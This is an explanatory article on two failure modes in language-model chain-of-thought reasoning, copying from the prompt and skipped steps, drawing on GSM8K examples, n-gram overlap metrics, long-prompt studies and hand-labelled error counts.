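# Copying from the prompt and skipped steps in chain-of-thought reasoning

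## What are prompt copying and skipped steps in a chain of thought?

A language model asked to reason step by step writes out intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Prompt copying and skipped steps in this text can both lead to a wrong answer. A model copies from the prompt when it repeats words or whole sentences from the input it receives, which does harm when the copied text replaces a new inference. A skipped step is an inference that is part of the solution but missing from the written chain. The model may still answer correctly, but if the answer is wrong because the step is missing, the failure is called a missing-step error. Most of the early evidence comes from school word problems, where anyone can compare the chain with the question to see what it repeats and what it leaves out.

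### How a model turns scores into text

A language model builds text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes in everything so far, both the prompt and its own output, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5, the first token's probability rises to about 0.87 and the last one's falls to about 0.02.

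The decoding method is the rule for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after cutting the list to the k most probable candidates (top-k sampling). Contrastive decoding, the main method in the later sections, chooses tokens to which a strong model assigns a higher probability than a weak one does. With any of these methods, the chosen token is added to the text and the cycle repeats, but earlier tokens cannot be changed. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that models at the time could not correct their own errors, so a solution that went wrong soon became unrecoverable.

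### Chain-of-thought prompting

Prompting means steering a model through its input, without retraining it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked questions, called exemplars, into the prompt, each with its reasoning written out before the answer. In one, a boy has five toys and gets two more from each parent. The solution is that he gets four more toys, and 5 + 4 = 9. The model is then given a new question and answers it in the same way. With PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this raised accuracy on a set of grade-school problems from 17.9% to 56.9%.

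Wei and colleagues also tested whether the written steps themselves caused the improvement. On the same problems, LaMDA 137B, a smaller Google model, scored 6.5% with ordinary exemplars and 14.3% with chains of thought. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. So neither extra tokens alone nor reasoning written after the answer helped. When models like these left out a step, they quite likely hadn't used it to solve the problem.

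*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that exemplars are optional. Kojima, Gu and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, then ran the model twice, first to produce the chain and then, with the chain in the prompt, to extract the answer. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7% on the same kind of problem. Eight exemplars still did better, at 48.7%.

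Both groups used greedy decoding. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead sampled 40 chains for each question and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This method, called self-consistency, raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. It is based on the intuition that sound chains tend to agree on an answer, while faulty ones tend to give different answers. A chain that skips a step can therefore be outvoted, unless most of the chains skip the same step.

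Later models write a chain of thought without being asked. When Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, they left out the step-by-step instruction for OpenAI's o1 series, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini Thinking, because training had already taught these models to reason that way. OpenAI's guide to o1 advised users to omit it too. DeepSeek-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and receives a reward for correct answers. According to *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), R1 showed that strong reasoning can emerge from this training alone, without human-written solutions to imitate. The resulting chains, called reasoning traces, are much longer than the chains of 2022, which ran to a handful of sentences. On one test with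 very long prompts, Fang and colleagues recorded traces of around 21,000 tokens from DeepSeek-V3.2, and far longer ones where the model copied heavily.

### GSM8K and the grocery bill

The grade-school problems behind the percentages above come from GSM8K, a dataset that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021. It has about 8,500 questions written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The reference solutions are in ordinary prose instead of bare equations. Cobbe and colleagues thought the main difficulty was both interpreting the question properly and reasoning through the steps, which makes the dataset a natural place to look for chains of thought that repeat the question or lose part of it.

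GSM8K is no longer a useful test of current models. By early 2025 frontier models scored around 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting it. It is usually described as "saturated", which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines to mean that the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed. Faulty questions explain part of the remaining gap to 100%. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in about 5% of the questions, although some real model errors remained after their clean-up. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 re-run of number-swapped variants, concludes that newer models handle elementary arithmetic robustly. Error rates from 2022 therefore don't describe current models, but the individual chains are still useful because they are short enough to examine line by line.

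One example, from the appendix of Wei and colleagues' paper, contains both failures. Stephen's online grocery bill is $40. The delivery vendor adds a 25% fee and a $3 delivery charge, and Stephen adds a $4 tip. The task is to find the final price after the extra fees. Two sizes of PaLM treated the quantities as follows.

| In the question | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| $40 bill | restated as "the final price" | restated as the bill |
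| 25% fee | 125% of $40 = $50 | 25% of $40 = $10 |
| $3 delivery charge | $50 + $3 = $53 | listed, then added |
| $4 tip | absent | listed, then added |
| Answer | $53 | $57 |

The smaller model's chain begins, "The final price of Stephen's groceries was $40.00." The phrase "the final price of Stephen's groceries" appears word for word in the question's last sentence, where it names the unknown, but the chain applies it to the one figure already known. The resulting statement is false, and the chain contradicts it a few lines later by using the same phrase for $53. Other copied phrases are harmless, such as "$3.00 in delivery fees", which the chain uses correctly.

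Near the end, the chain reaches $50, adds the delivery charge, and stops without restating or adding the tip. One more line, $53 + $4 = $57, would have corrected the answer. Wei and colleagues therefore classified the error as "one step missing", a category that included 18 of the 45 PaLM 62B errors they read. The sentence about the tip is the only part of the question that would have been useful for this chain to copy. The 540B chain restates all four amounts, then sums them.

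The false opening did not cause the wrong total, because the chain still calculates the 25% fee correctly and the whole $4 shortfall comes from the missing tip. Calling the missing tip a skipped step is also debatable. The question asks for the price "after the extra fees", and a reader could argue that a tip is not a fee. If so, the model misunderstood the question and skipped nothing. The chain never mentions the tip, so the text alone doesn't show which happened.

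### What the two failures are not

Restating a fact in order to use it is ordinary good practice. In another problem from the same appendix, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. LaMDA's chain repeats the first two sentences of the question word for word, then multiplies 60 by 9 and correctly gives 540. Fang and colleagues, who tested much longer prompts, also conclude that copying is harmful only when it is indiscriminate. Their prompts surround the relevant conditions with so much filler that a model that copies freely will mostly copy filler. A GSM8K question contains very little filler, and repeating all of it takes only a few dozen tokens.

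A model can also loop, meaning that it gets stuck repeating its own earlier output rather than text from the prompt. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often gave no readable answer, in some cases because of repetition, and Wang and colleagues name repetitiveness as a weakness of greedy decoding in general. Fang and colleagues use the term "repetitive copying" for copying from the prompt, which can cause confusion. A model may also do both, copying a sentence from the question and then looping on it.

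Arithmetic slips leave the structure of the solution intact. When LaMDA was asked for the number of thorns on 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, it wrote the correct product, 3 × 25 × 8, but evaluated it as 300 instead of 600. A calculator would fix this error, and Cobbe and colleagues found such slips common enough that they trained their models to use one. Symbol-mapping errors, as Wei and colleagues call them, are closer to copying, because the model uses the wrong number from the question in an otherwise correct step. In a salary problem, LaMDA multiplied 15 weekly hours by 30, the hourly wage, when it needed the 50 weeks of the year. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate category for number-copy errors, which are nearly the opposite of prompt copying because the model fails to copy a number correctly. Most of the non-logical errors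 on GSM8K-type problems were miscalculations, and only a small share were number-copy errors.

Misreading the question is the error hardest to distinguish from a skipped step. In a problem where a 4-foot wire is cut into 6-inch pieces, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 to get 24 pieces. Adding the missing conversion from feet to inches would not correct the chain, because it multiplies where it should divide. Wei and colleagues sorted errors by the change that would make the chain correct, so an error counts as a missing step only if adding a step is enough, without changing existing lines. They did not always apply this test strictly. In a problem about four schools that each send two basketball teams, with a coach for every team, PaLM 62B added 4 coaches where there were 8. They labeled this error "one step missing", although fixing it means changing an existing line. They describe the scheme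 as coarse, which seems fair.

Copying and skipping can occur separately. The chain for the sprint problem copies heavily from the prompt but skips no steps. In a problem where a third of 60 workers quit and then 10 more do, LaMDA's chain copies little of the question's wording and writes "60 - 1/3 = 40" without working out that a third of 60 is 20. It still reaches the correct answer, 30. In another problem, one third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go to eat. The chain calculates 12 for each group, then gives 12 as the number left without subtracting anything. The answer is right only because the three groups happen to be equal, which hides the skipped step.

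Copying and skipped steps also occur together, and the copied words can then appear where the inference should be. One LaMDA chain deals with two recipes, the first with 20 instructions and the second with twice as many. It restates this closely, calculates that the second has 40, and concludes that the cook must read 40 instructions "to prepare the two dishes", a phrase from the question. The chain should have added 20 and 40 just before this conclusion, but it skips that step. This doesn't prove that the copying caused the omission, because correct chains in the same appendix also end by putting a number into the question's phrase.

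## How is copying measured, and does it go with wrong answers?

A reader can pick out copied phrases by eye in a chain of six sentences, but studies of copying compare hundreds or thousands of chains, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Researchers therefore use a program to count the text each chain shares with its prompt. The result depends heavily on what the program counts as shared, as the grocery problem shows.

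### Counting shared words

The simplest measures ignore word order. Token precision is the share of the chain's tokens that also occur in the prompt, so it is high when the chain adds few words of its own. Token recall is the share of the prompt's tokens that also occur in the chain.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, computed both for 26,000 GSM8K chains sampled with contrastive decoding and a matching set from ordinary sampling. They found less copying in the contrastive set and suggest that this may be related to better reasoning, because text copied from the prompt adds no new information to the problem. This is a plausible argument about what copied text contains, but whether copying helps or hurts the model has to be tested empirically.

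On the grocery problem, precision gives the same score, 100%, to the smaller model's false opening and to the sentence it needed from the larger model's chain. All eight words of the opening, "The final price of Stephen's groceries was $40.00", occur somewhere in the question, and so do all four words of the needed sentence, "The tip was $4.00". Any solution to a word problem consists largely of the question's names and numbers, so a measure that ignores word order can't distinguish a copied phrase from a new statement.

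### The overlap rate

Most later work counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens or words. The program slides a window of length n along the chain, one token at a time, and checks whether each run also occurs in the prompt. The overlap rate is the share of windows that match:

Overlap_n(y‖x) = (number of n-token windows in y that also occur in x) / (m − n + 1)

Here x is the prompt, y is the chain, m is the chain's length in tokens, and m − n + 1 is the number of windows in the chain. A phrase counts every time it appears in the chain, even if it appears only once in the prompt. A model that copies a sentence and then keeps repeating it will therefore get a very high score.

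The calculation is easy to do by hand using words in place of tokens. The false opening has eight words, which form six overlapping three-word windows. Four appear in the question: "the final price", "final price of", "price of Stephen's" and "of Stephen's groceries". The last two, which contain "was" and the wrong figure, do not.

| Sentence | Shared words | Shared 3-grams | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
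| "The final price of Stephen's groceries was $40.00" | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 | false |
| "The tip was $4.00" | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | true, and needed |

Over the whole chains, counting only windows that stay within a sentence, 10 of the smaller model's 50 windows (20%) match the question, and none of the larger model's 40 do. The smaller model's answer is wrong and the larger model's is right, so more overlap goes with the wrong answer here. But the error came from the missing tip, not the copying, and four of the ten matches come from a later line where the model correctly uses the question's phrase to label its own total. Nobody checks what caused each error and each match in this way when there are thousands of chains.

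The rate measures different kinds of copying depending on n. Three-word sequences often recur because they are stock phrases or names of quantities, so the 3-gram rate measures the total amount of shared wording. Ten-word sequences rarely recur by accident, so a high 10-gram rate suggests that whole passages were copied. The longest copied run in either grocery chain of thought is six words, so neither has a 10-gram match.

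Research on faster text generation gives an idea of how many short matches are accidental. In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the large model keeps only those it would have produced itself. One such method looks for an earlier passage that matches the latest tokens and guesses that the model will continue copying it. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Eisenstadt, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that in reasoning-heavy tasks, the model wrote something else after more than half of these matches.

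The paper's own method predicts a copy only when five tokens match earlier text and a small classifier that reads the model's internal state also predicts one. On competition mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, an existing method that used only text matches tried to copy at 30% of steps and had 2.1 tokens accepted on average. The stricter method tried at 18% of steps and had 5.4 accepted. These figures don't measure overlap with the prompt, because the matching passage may also come from the model's own output. They do suggest that a 3-gram count overstates how much a model actually copies.

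### What the overlap rate misses

The measure doesn't detect paraphrase. The larger model's chain of thought for the grocery problem restates all four amounts in the question but scores zero, because it never uses three of the question's words in a row. A model that reworded an entire irrelevant paragraph would also score close to zero, although it would waste as many tokens as one that copied the paragraph exactly.

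Wording counts as copied even when the solution needs it. For example, the harmless phrase "$3.00 in delivery fees" adds two matches to the smaller model's score. The score also depends on what the researcher includes in the prompt. If the eight exemplars count as well as the question, the closing phrase "The answer is" becomes a match in every chain that follows their format.

The rate also depends on prompt length. An 8,000-token prompt contains at most 7,998 different 3-grams and a 64,000-token prompt up to 63,998, so the same chain has more chances to match the longer prompt. A fair comparison across lengths would subtract the overlap between each chain and an unrelated prompt of the same length.

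Other measures address some of these weaknesses. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, find the copied fragments in an answer and compute two numbers from their lengths. Copy coverage is the total length of the fragments divided by the length of the answer. Copy density is calculated the same way, except that each fragment's length is squared before they are added, which gives long runs more weight. If a 20-word answer contains ten copied words, coverage is 0.5 however the words are arranged, but density is 5 if they form one run and 1 if they form five separate pairs. These measures don't require choosing n, but they still count necessary names and miss paraphrase.

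### Seven reasoning models on long prompts

Fang and colleagues ran the largest diagnostic study of copying in reasoning traces. They used *GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a program modelled on GSM8K that produces arithmetic problems of any length. The program generates a random network of quantities, some of which depend on others, then turns it into sentences about, for example, the animals in several zoos. The number of operations in a problem is the number of calculations in its shortest solution.

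The program lengthens the prompt by adding quantities that depend on the needed ones but that no needed quantity depends on. This filler reads like the rest of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried retrieval systems, which pick out the passages most similar to the question, but these could not tell the filler from the essential statements. The only reliable way to find out what matters is to trace the dependencies, which may require a model to write out many statements.

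Fang and colleagues gave seven reasoning models problems of 10 to 20 operations in prompts of about 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-3.5-Plus, GLM-4.7, QwQ-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-9B. At 8,000 tokens, the 3-gram overlap ranged from 20.0% for Claude to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. It rose with prompt length for every model. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, it rose from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus.

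Some of this increase may come from longer prompts containing more 3-grams, but chance can't explain the 10-gram figures. At 64,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B had a 10-gram overlap of 52.7%, so more than half of the ten-token windows in its traces came straight from the prompt. Fang and colleagues treat matches of this length as unambiguous transcription, which is slightly too strong for this benchmark because some of its quantities have long names. For example, "average number of newborn children per adult penguin in South Zoo" has eleven words, so a model that merely mentions it produces two 10-word matches. But names alone are unlikely to account for half a trace.

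To examine whether copying goes with wrong answers, they sorted the traces from their main case, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64,000 tokens, by 10-gram overlap. The table below totals the counts they report separately for each number of operations.

| 10-gram overlap | Traces | Accuracy | Accuracy at 10 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 208 | 55% | 62.5% of 104 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 64% | 68.8% of 372 |
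| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 11% | 6.2% of 48 |
| 0.6 and above | 16 | 0% | 0% of 4 |

Average trace length stayed at around 21,000 tokens up to an overlap of 0.4, then rose to more than 58,000. Accuracy also fell at higher overlap in the other six models, and traces became longer in all of them except Claude.

### The grounding ratio

Since the program that writes the problems knows which sentences the answer depends on, Fang and colleagues could also measure what the models copied. They split each prompt into key evidence, which the answer needs, and distractor text, which it doesn't. The grounding ratio divides the overlap with one by the overlap with the other:

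r = Overlap_10(y‖key evidence) / Overlap_10(y‖distractor text)

If 12% of a trace's windows match the key evidence and 6% match the distractor text, the ratio is 2. If 24% match the distractor text instead, the ratio falls to 0.5, even though the trace contains just as much of the key evidence.

The ratio was markedly higher in DeepSeek-V3.2's correct traces than in its incorrect ones, because the correct traces overlapped more with key evidence and less with distractor text. Five of the six other models also had a higher median ratio when they answered correctly. The exception was again Claude, which copied so little (94% of its traces had a 10-gram overlap below 0.2) that the ratio was a poor way to distinguish its correct traces from its incorrect ones.

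These results are the basis for the view that only indiscriminate copying, which Fang and colleagues call insufficient grounding, does harm. The data fit this view but would also fit a weaker one, because a correct solution has to state the quantities it uses, which produces overlap with the key evidence. A higher ratio in correct traces is therefore partly a consequence of solving the problem. The lower distractor overlap is stronger evidence because a correct solution doesn't require it. A model may need to write out some irrelevant statements before it can rule them out.

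Claude's results also need some caution because an overlap rate is only meaningful if the researcher has the raw trace, and some developers hide or condense it. *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning over long inputs, notes that Google's interface returned the number of reasoning tokens for Gemini 3 Pro but not their content. If Claude's traces were condensed, that would lower their overlap and keep their length steady. Hidden or condensed traces also make it hard for outsiders to repeat the study on newer closed models.

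### Does the copying cause the errors?

Hard problems could produce both more copying and more wrong answers, even if the copying didn't cause the errors. To test this, Fang and colleagues compared traces with the same number of operations. The last column of the table above shows their largest group, traces with 10 operations. Accuracy there is 62.5% in the lowest overlap bin, 68.8% in the next, and 6.2% and 0% in the two bins above 0.4. Accuracy also drops sharply above 0.4 in the groups with 15 to 20 operations, but each of those groups has only 8 to 12 traces between 0.4 and 0.6 and at most five above 0.6.

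Moderate copying does no visible harm. In six of the seven groups, traces with an overlap between 0.2 and 0.4 were more accurate than those below 0.2. This doesn't fit well with the idea that each copied passage damages the reasoning a little. There seems instead to be a threshold above which copying stops being ordinary use of the prompt and signals that something has gone badly wrong.

The counts also limit how many errors copying could explain. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave about 461 wrong answers in 1,050 traces, and about 352 of them came from traces with an overlap below 0.4. Even if copying caused every error in the other traces, it would account for less than a quarter of the total, so most of the model's errors on this task must have other causes. If the heavily copied traces had been as accurate as the rest, overall accuracy would have risen from 56% to 62%, a worthwhile gain.

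Problems with the same number of operations can differ a good deal in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues generate some problems in a forward order, from details to totals, and others in reverse, where the model has to work back from a total to a missing detail. On the medium-difficulty subset, 17 of the 18 models they tested did worse on the reverse problems. Of two problems with 10 operations, the harder one may lead a model both to reread the prompt more and to fail more often.

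A bigger problem is that many of the heavily copied traces may never have reached an answer. A trace that hits the model's output limit counts as wrong, however good its reasoning was up to that point. Fang and colleagues report that most high-overlap traces from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-9B hit the limit. They give no such count for DeepSeek-V3.2, and they don't state the limit they used. Google Cloud lists a maximum output of 65,536 tokens for its hosted version of DeepSeek-V3.2. If the study used a similar limit, many of the 16 traces in the top bin probably hit it, since they averaged more than 58,000 tokens.

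In one of their case studies, a Qwen3.5 model had to find the three most frequent words in a long list of nonsense words. It tried to list and count them, copied thousands of words from the prompt, and used up its 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. Its overlap was 97.6%.

Zhou and colleagues had already run into this problem while building the benchmark. On their easiest subset, accuracy dropped suddenly as problems grew, because the models' long chains hit output limits of around 4,000 tokens. They attributed the drop to the limit rather than the models' ability, and changed the task.

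If a model uses so many tokens copying the prompt that it has none left for the calculation, the copying caused the failure, at least under that token limit. But the order could also be reversed. A model that has lost track of the problem may keep going back to the prompt, and high overlap would then be a sign that it was already failing. Rerunning the same problems with a larger limit would help separate the two explanations, as would reporting accuracy only for the traces that finished. Claude's results suggest that the limit isn't the only factor, since its accuracy fell with higher overlap while its traces stayed the same length. However, 94% of its traces were in the lowest overlap range, so that decline is based on few cases.

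It would also be useful to know when copying is a sensible method. Copying every item into a list is a reasonable way to count things in a long text, provided the list fits. *Oolong* found that a higher setting for reasoning effort helped on shorter inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens, and at 256,000 the high setting did slightly worse than the low one. The paper hypothesizes that extra effort leads models to go through the items one by one while there is still room. If that is right, the same approach that helps on a short prompt could use up the available tokens on a long one.

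### Short prompts

On short prompts, estimates of how often models repeat their input range from almost never to most of the time, depending on the definition. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues, 2026) uses a very strict definition, counting an output as an echo only if it begins with the whole prompt or at least the first 40% of the prompt's tokens. The study tested six small instruction-tuned models on two sets of 384 prompts. One set contained only prompts that had already led to copying in at least one trial. The other came from feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts, ten times.

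Even on this material, echoes were rare when the models sampled at a temperature of 1, with rates between 0.01% and 9%. Greedy decoding usually raised the rate, to as much as 12.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. Okulska and colleagues warn against treating these figures as rates for everyday use. The prompts were not reasoning problems, and the definition excludes copying that starts later in the output.

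Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, counted restatements by meaning and found them in 71% to 86% of GSM8K traces from three open reasoning models. Their detector is a small neural network that compares the question with the first 32 words of the trace, so it also catches an opening such as "The problem is asking for the radius". They trained it on labels from GPT-4.1, and it matched GPT-4.1's labels on about 91% of new cases. It is less clear where the restatement ends. The restatements they measured averaged 219 tokens, while the grocery question has 55 words, so a good part of what they count as restating is probably early reasoning.

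Here, by contrast, restating the question was associated with higher accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on R1's traces, solved 63.8% of the 985 problems where it restated the question and 57.2% of the 334 where it didn't. Hao and colleagues point out that they did not match the two groups for difficulty, so this is no better as causal evidence than the long-prompt results.

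Copying also went with better output in work on answering questions from documents. Long and colleagues analysed six models' answers to 839 questions, in which annotators had marked every word that the source text didn't support. The models that copied more, by both coverage and density, had fewer unsupported words. However, the comparison covers only six models, and quoting is often right in such tasks because the answer is already in the text, whereas the answer to a word problem is a number that the prompt doesn't contain.

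Hao and colleagues intervened in the traces. They collected GSM8K problems that a model had got wrong, cut each trace off halfway, and let the model continue from there, either with no added text or after inserting the phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:". Both versions used the same questions, settings and random seeds.

| Model | Correct without the phrase | Correct with the phrase |
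|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The two reasoning models recovered more often when sent back to the question, but the base model, which had no reasoning training, did not. This is the most direct evidence on causation so far, and it contradicts any general claim that repeating the prompt is harmful. However, the experiment used only failed traces, so it can't show how often the same phrase would make a successful one fail. It also didn't test a neutral interruption of the same length, which might have helped too. A separate test on harder problems did include generic filler such as "Hmm", and a reminder followed by the question itself worked better.

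They also trained models on two sets of GSM8K solutions that were nearly identical, except that only one set began by restating the question. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.2% on GSM8K with the restatements and 90.8% without. On MathQA, a multiple-choice set that was not in the training data, it scored 58.8% with them and 47.0% without. With the restatements, the distilled DeepSeek model did better on MathQA (34.8% against 31.4%) but worse on GSM8K under strict scoring (78.2% against 80.5%). The solutions with restatements were also longer, averaging 175 tokens against 136, so the extra length may explain part of the gains.

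## How are skipped steps detected, and how common are they?

To detect a skipped step, someone must first decide what the chain should have contained, whereas a program can find copied text by searching the prompt. A person can judge what is missing by reading the chain, or researchers can compare the chain with a reference solution or a formal proof. When people labelled wrong answers on GSM8K by hand, they found a missing step in roughly a fifth to two fifths of them. In one formal test, about one step in forty skipped something. These results don't conflict, because the first is a share of wrong answers and the second is a share of individual steps.

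### Labelling by hand

Wei and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen wrong GSM8K chains from LaMDA 137B and asked what change would make each one correct. Four had only arithmetic errors that a calculator would fix. Eight used a wrong number in an otherwise sound equation, and 11 (22%) were missing just one step. The other 27 needed substantial rewriting, almost always because the model had misunderstood something, and eight of these were also incoherent.

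Wei and colleagues then sorted 45 errors from PaLM 62B into 20 misunderstandings, 18 cases with one step missing (40%) and 7 other errors, which included invented facts and repetitive output. PaLM 540B solved a substantial share of the problems in all three groups. They consider this consistent with larger models acquiring a range of reasoning skills, but note that larger models often differ in other ways too, such as training compute.

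This result was close to guaranteed because PaLM 62B failed on 70.1% of GSM8K and PaLM 540B on 43.1%, so the larger model must have solved at least 38% of the problems the smaller one got wrong. A more informative question is whether larger models stop skipping steps sooner than they stop misunderstanding questions, but groups of 18 and 20 errors are too small to show this unless the difference is very large.

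*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) used similar categories to classify errors by OpenAI's text-davinci-002. To test whether exemplars need valid reasoning, Wang and colleagues wrote a second set whose steps made no logical sense. Accuracy on 800 GSM8K problems fell only from 48.5% to 39.5%. On 196 problems, one prompt led to the right answer and the other didn't. From these, they labelled 20 errors made with each prompt. One step was missing in 5 of the 20 errors with ordinary exemplars and in 7 of the 20 with invalid ones.

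A difference of two chains means very little. The sample also isn't typical of the model's errors, because it includes only problems that the same model solved with the other prompt. It leaves out problems the model failed with both prompts, and those may well involve more misunderstandings and fewer near misses.

The largest set of labels comes from Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*. Five experts marked nine kinds of error in chains for GSM8K and four datasets of reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. A missing step was the most common error in all five datasets and occurred in 396 of the 965 chains (41%). The GSM8K chains came from a version of GPT-3 trained on math word problems, and a second model picked the best of several solutions. Of these 200 chains, 81 had a missing step, 58 had a commonsense error and only 7 had an arithmetic error.

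| Labels by | Model | Chains read | Missing a step | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | LaMDA 137B | 50 wrong | 11 (22%) | 13–35% |
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM 62B | 45 wrong | 18 (40%) | 27–55% |
| Wang and colleagues | text-davinci-002, ordinary exemplars | 20 wrong | 5 (25%) | 11–47% |
| Wang and colleagues | text-davinci-002, invalid exemplars | 20 wrong | 7 (35%) | 18–57% |
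| Golovneva and colleagues | GPT-3 with a second model | 200 right or wrong | 81 (40.5%) | 34–47% |

The intervals show only the uncertainty of a random sample of that size, and they are wide enough that LaMDA and PaLM 62B might not differ at all. A chain has to be nearly right for one missing step to be its only fault, and fewer of LaMDA's chains were nearly right. Even a real difference between the models therefore wouldn't establish that PaLM was more prone to skipping steps.

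The last row stands out because it includes correct answers. GPT-3 with its second model solved about 55% of GSM8K, so around 90 of the 200 chains were probably wrong. If 81 chains had a missing step, either nearly every wrong chain had one or the experts also found gaps in correct chains. The second is quite possible, because Golovneva and colleagues asked whether the chain lacked steps that "would make for a well-supported chain". Wei and colleagues used a narrower criterion, which required that adding one step make the chain correct.

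Chains with several faults are a problem for any scheme that gives each chain one label. In the LaMDA sample, 17 of the 50 chains contained a miscalculation on top of another error, and Wei and colleagues ignored these miscalculations when they assigned the other labels. Some of the 11 chains with a missing step might therefore still give a wrong answer even with the step added. Chains with two missing steps, or with one missing step and a misreading of the question, went into the group that needed substantial rewriting. The 22% is thus the share of errors in which a single missing step was the only fault apart from any miscalculation, and the share with any missing step could be considerably higher.

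Golovneva and colleagues allowed several labels per chain and recorded 286 errors in the 200 GSM8K chains, but a single fault can still fit several categories. Wei and colleagues counted the wire chain, which never converted feet to inches, as a misunderstanding. Golovneva and colleagues list not knowing how many inches are in a foot as a commonsense error, and a reader who noticed only the absent conversion might call the fault a missing step. Later tests of contrastive decoding and the Plan-and-Solve prompt used much the same categories, so their counts have the same weakness.

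Chains that reach the correct answer can also omit steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 such chains from LaMDA and found two that left out part of a calculation but were still easy to follow. In one, a customer saves 20 cents on each of 10 gallons of petrol, and the chain gives "20 x 10 = 2 dollars" without showing the conversion from 200 cents. Checking only chains with wrong answers will miss such cases.

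Hand labelling is also slow. Golovneva and colleagues found that anonymous crowd workers had trouble labelling the chains accurately, even when paid an average of more than $30 an hour. The study's experts needed about two and a half minutes per chain. At that speed, labelling the 26,000 chains in O'Brien and Lewis's copying comparison would take over 1,000 hours.

A language model could do the labelling much faster, and Hao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 this way to label restatements. Skipped steps are probably harder for a model to label. A restatement is in the text, but a reader who fills in a gap automatically won't notice it, and a model that can solve the problem may accept the chain because its conclusion is right. A model told to look for gaps could also find one in almost any solution, since no solution states everything. Researchers would need to compare the model's labels with human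 labels for missing steps in particular before trusting them, because good overall agreement might come mostly from errors that are easy to spot, such as wrong sums.

### Comparing with a reference solution

ROSCOE is a set of automatic scores for chains of thought, one of which is meant to detect missing steps. That score requires a reference solution and a neural network that turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

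To check whether some text b contains anything like the step a_i, the program compares a_i with every sentence in b, keeps the highest cosine, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

align(a_i → b) = (1 + max_j cos(a_i, b_j)) / 2

The missing-step score applies this to every step of the reference solution r and takes the lowest result:

Missing Step = min_i align(r_i → h)

Here h is the model's chain. A score near 1 means every reference step has a close match in the chain, and a low score means at least one step has no close match.

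Suppose a problem is to find the number of pairs of legs on a farm with ten two-legged and fifteen four-legged animals. The reference solution finds 20 legs, then 60 legs, then 80 in total, then 40 pairs. A model's chain stops at 80. If the best cosines for the four reference steps are 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.50, the alignments are 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.75. The score is the minimum, 0.75, which comes from the missing division by two. Taking the minimum makes sense because the average, about 0.92, would hide the gap.

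This method can penalize a good solution that doesn't resemble the reference. Another chain might count one pair of legs for each two-legged animal and two for each four-legged one, then add 10 and 30. That chain is correct and complete, but it has no step resembling "80 legs in total", so it could score as badly as the chain that left out the division. The method can also miss a skipped step. Sentences about a $3 delivery fee and a $4 tip are similar in wording and meaning, so a chain that includes only the fee might still appear to cover the tip.

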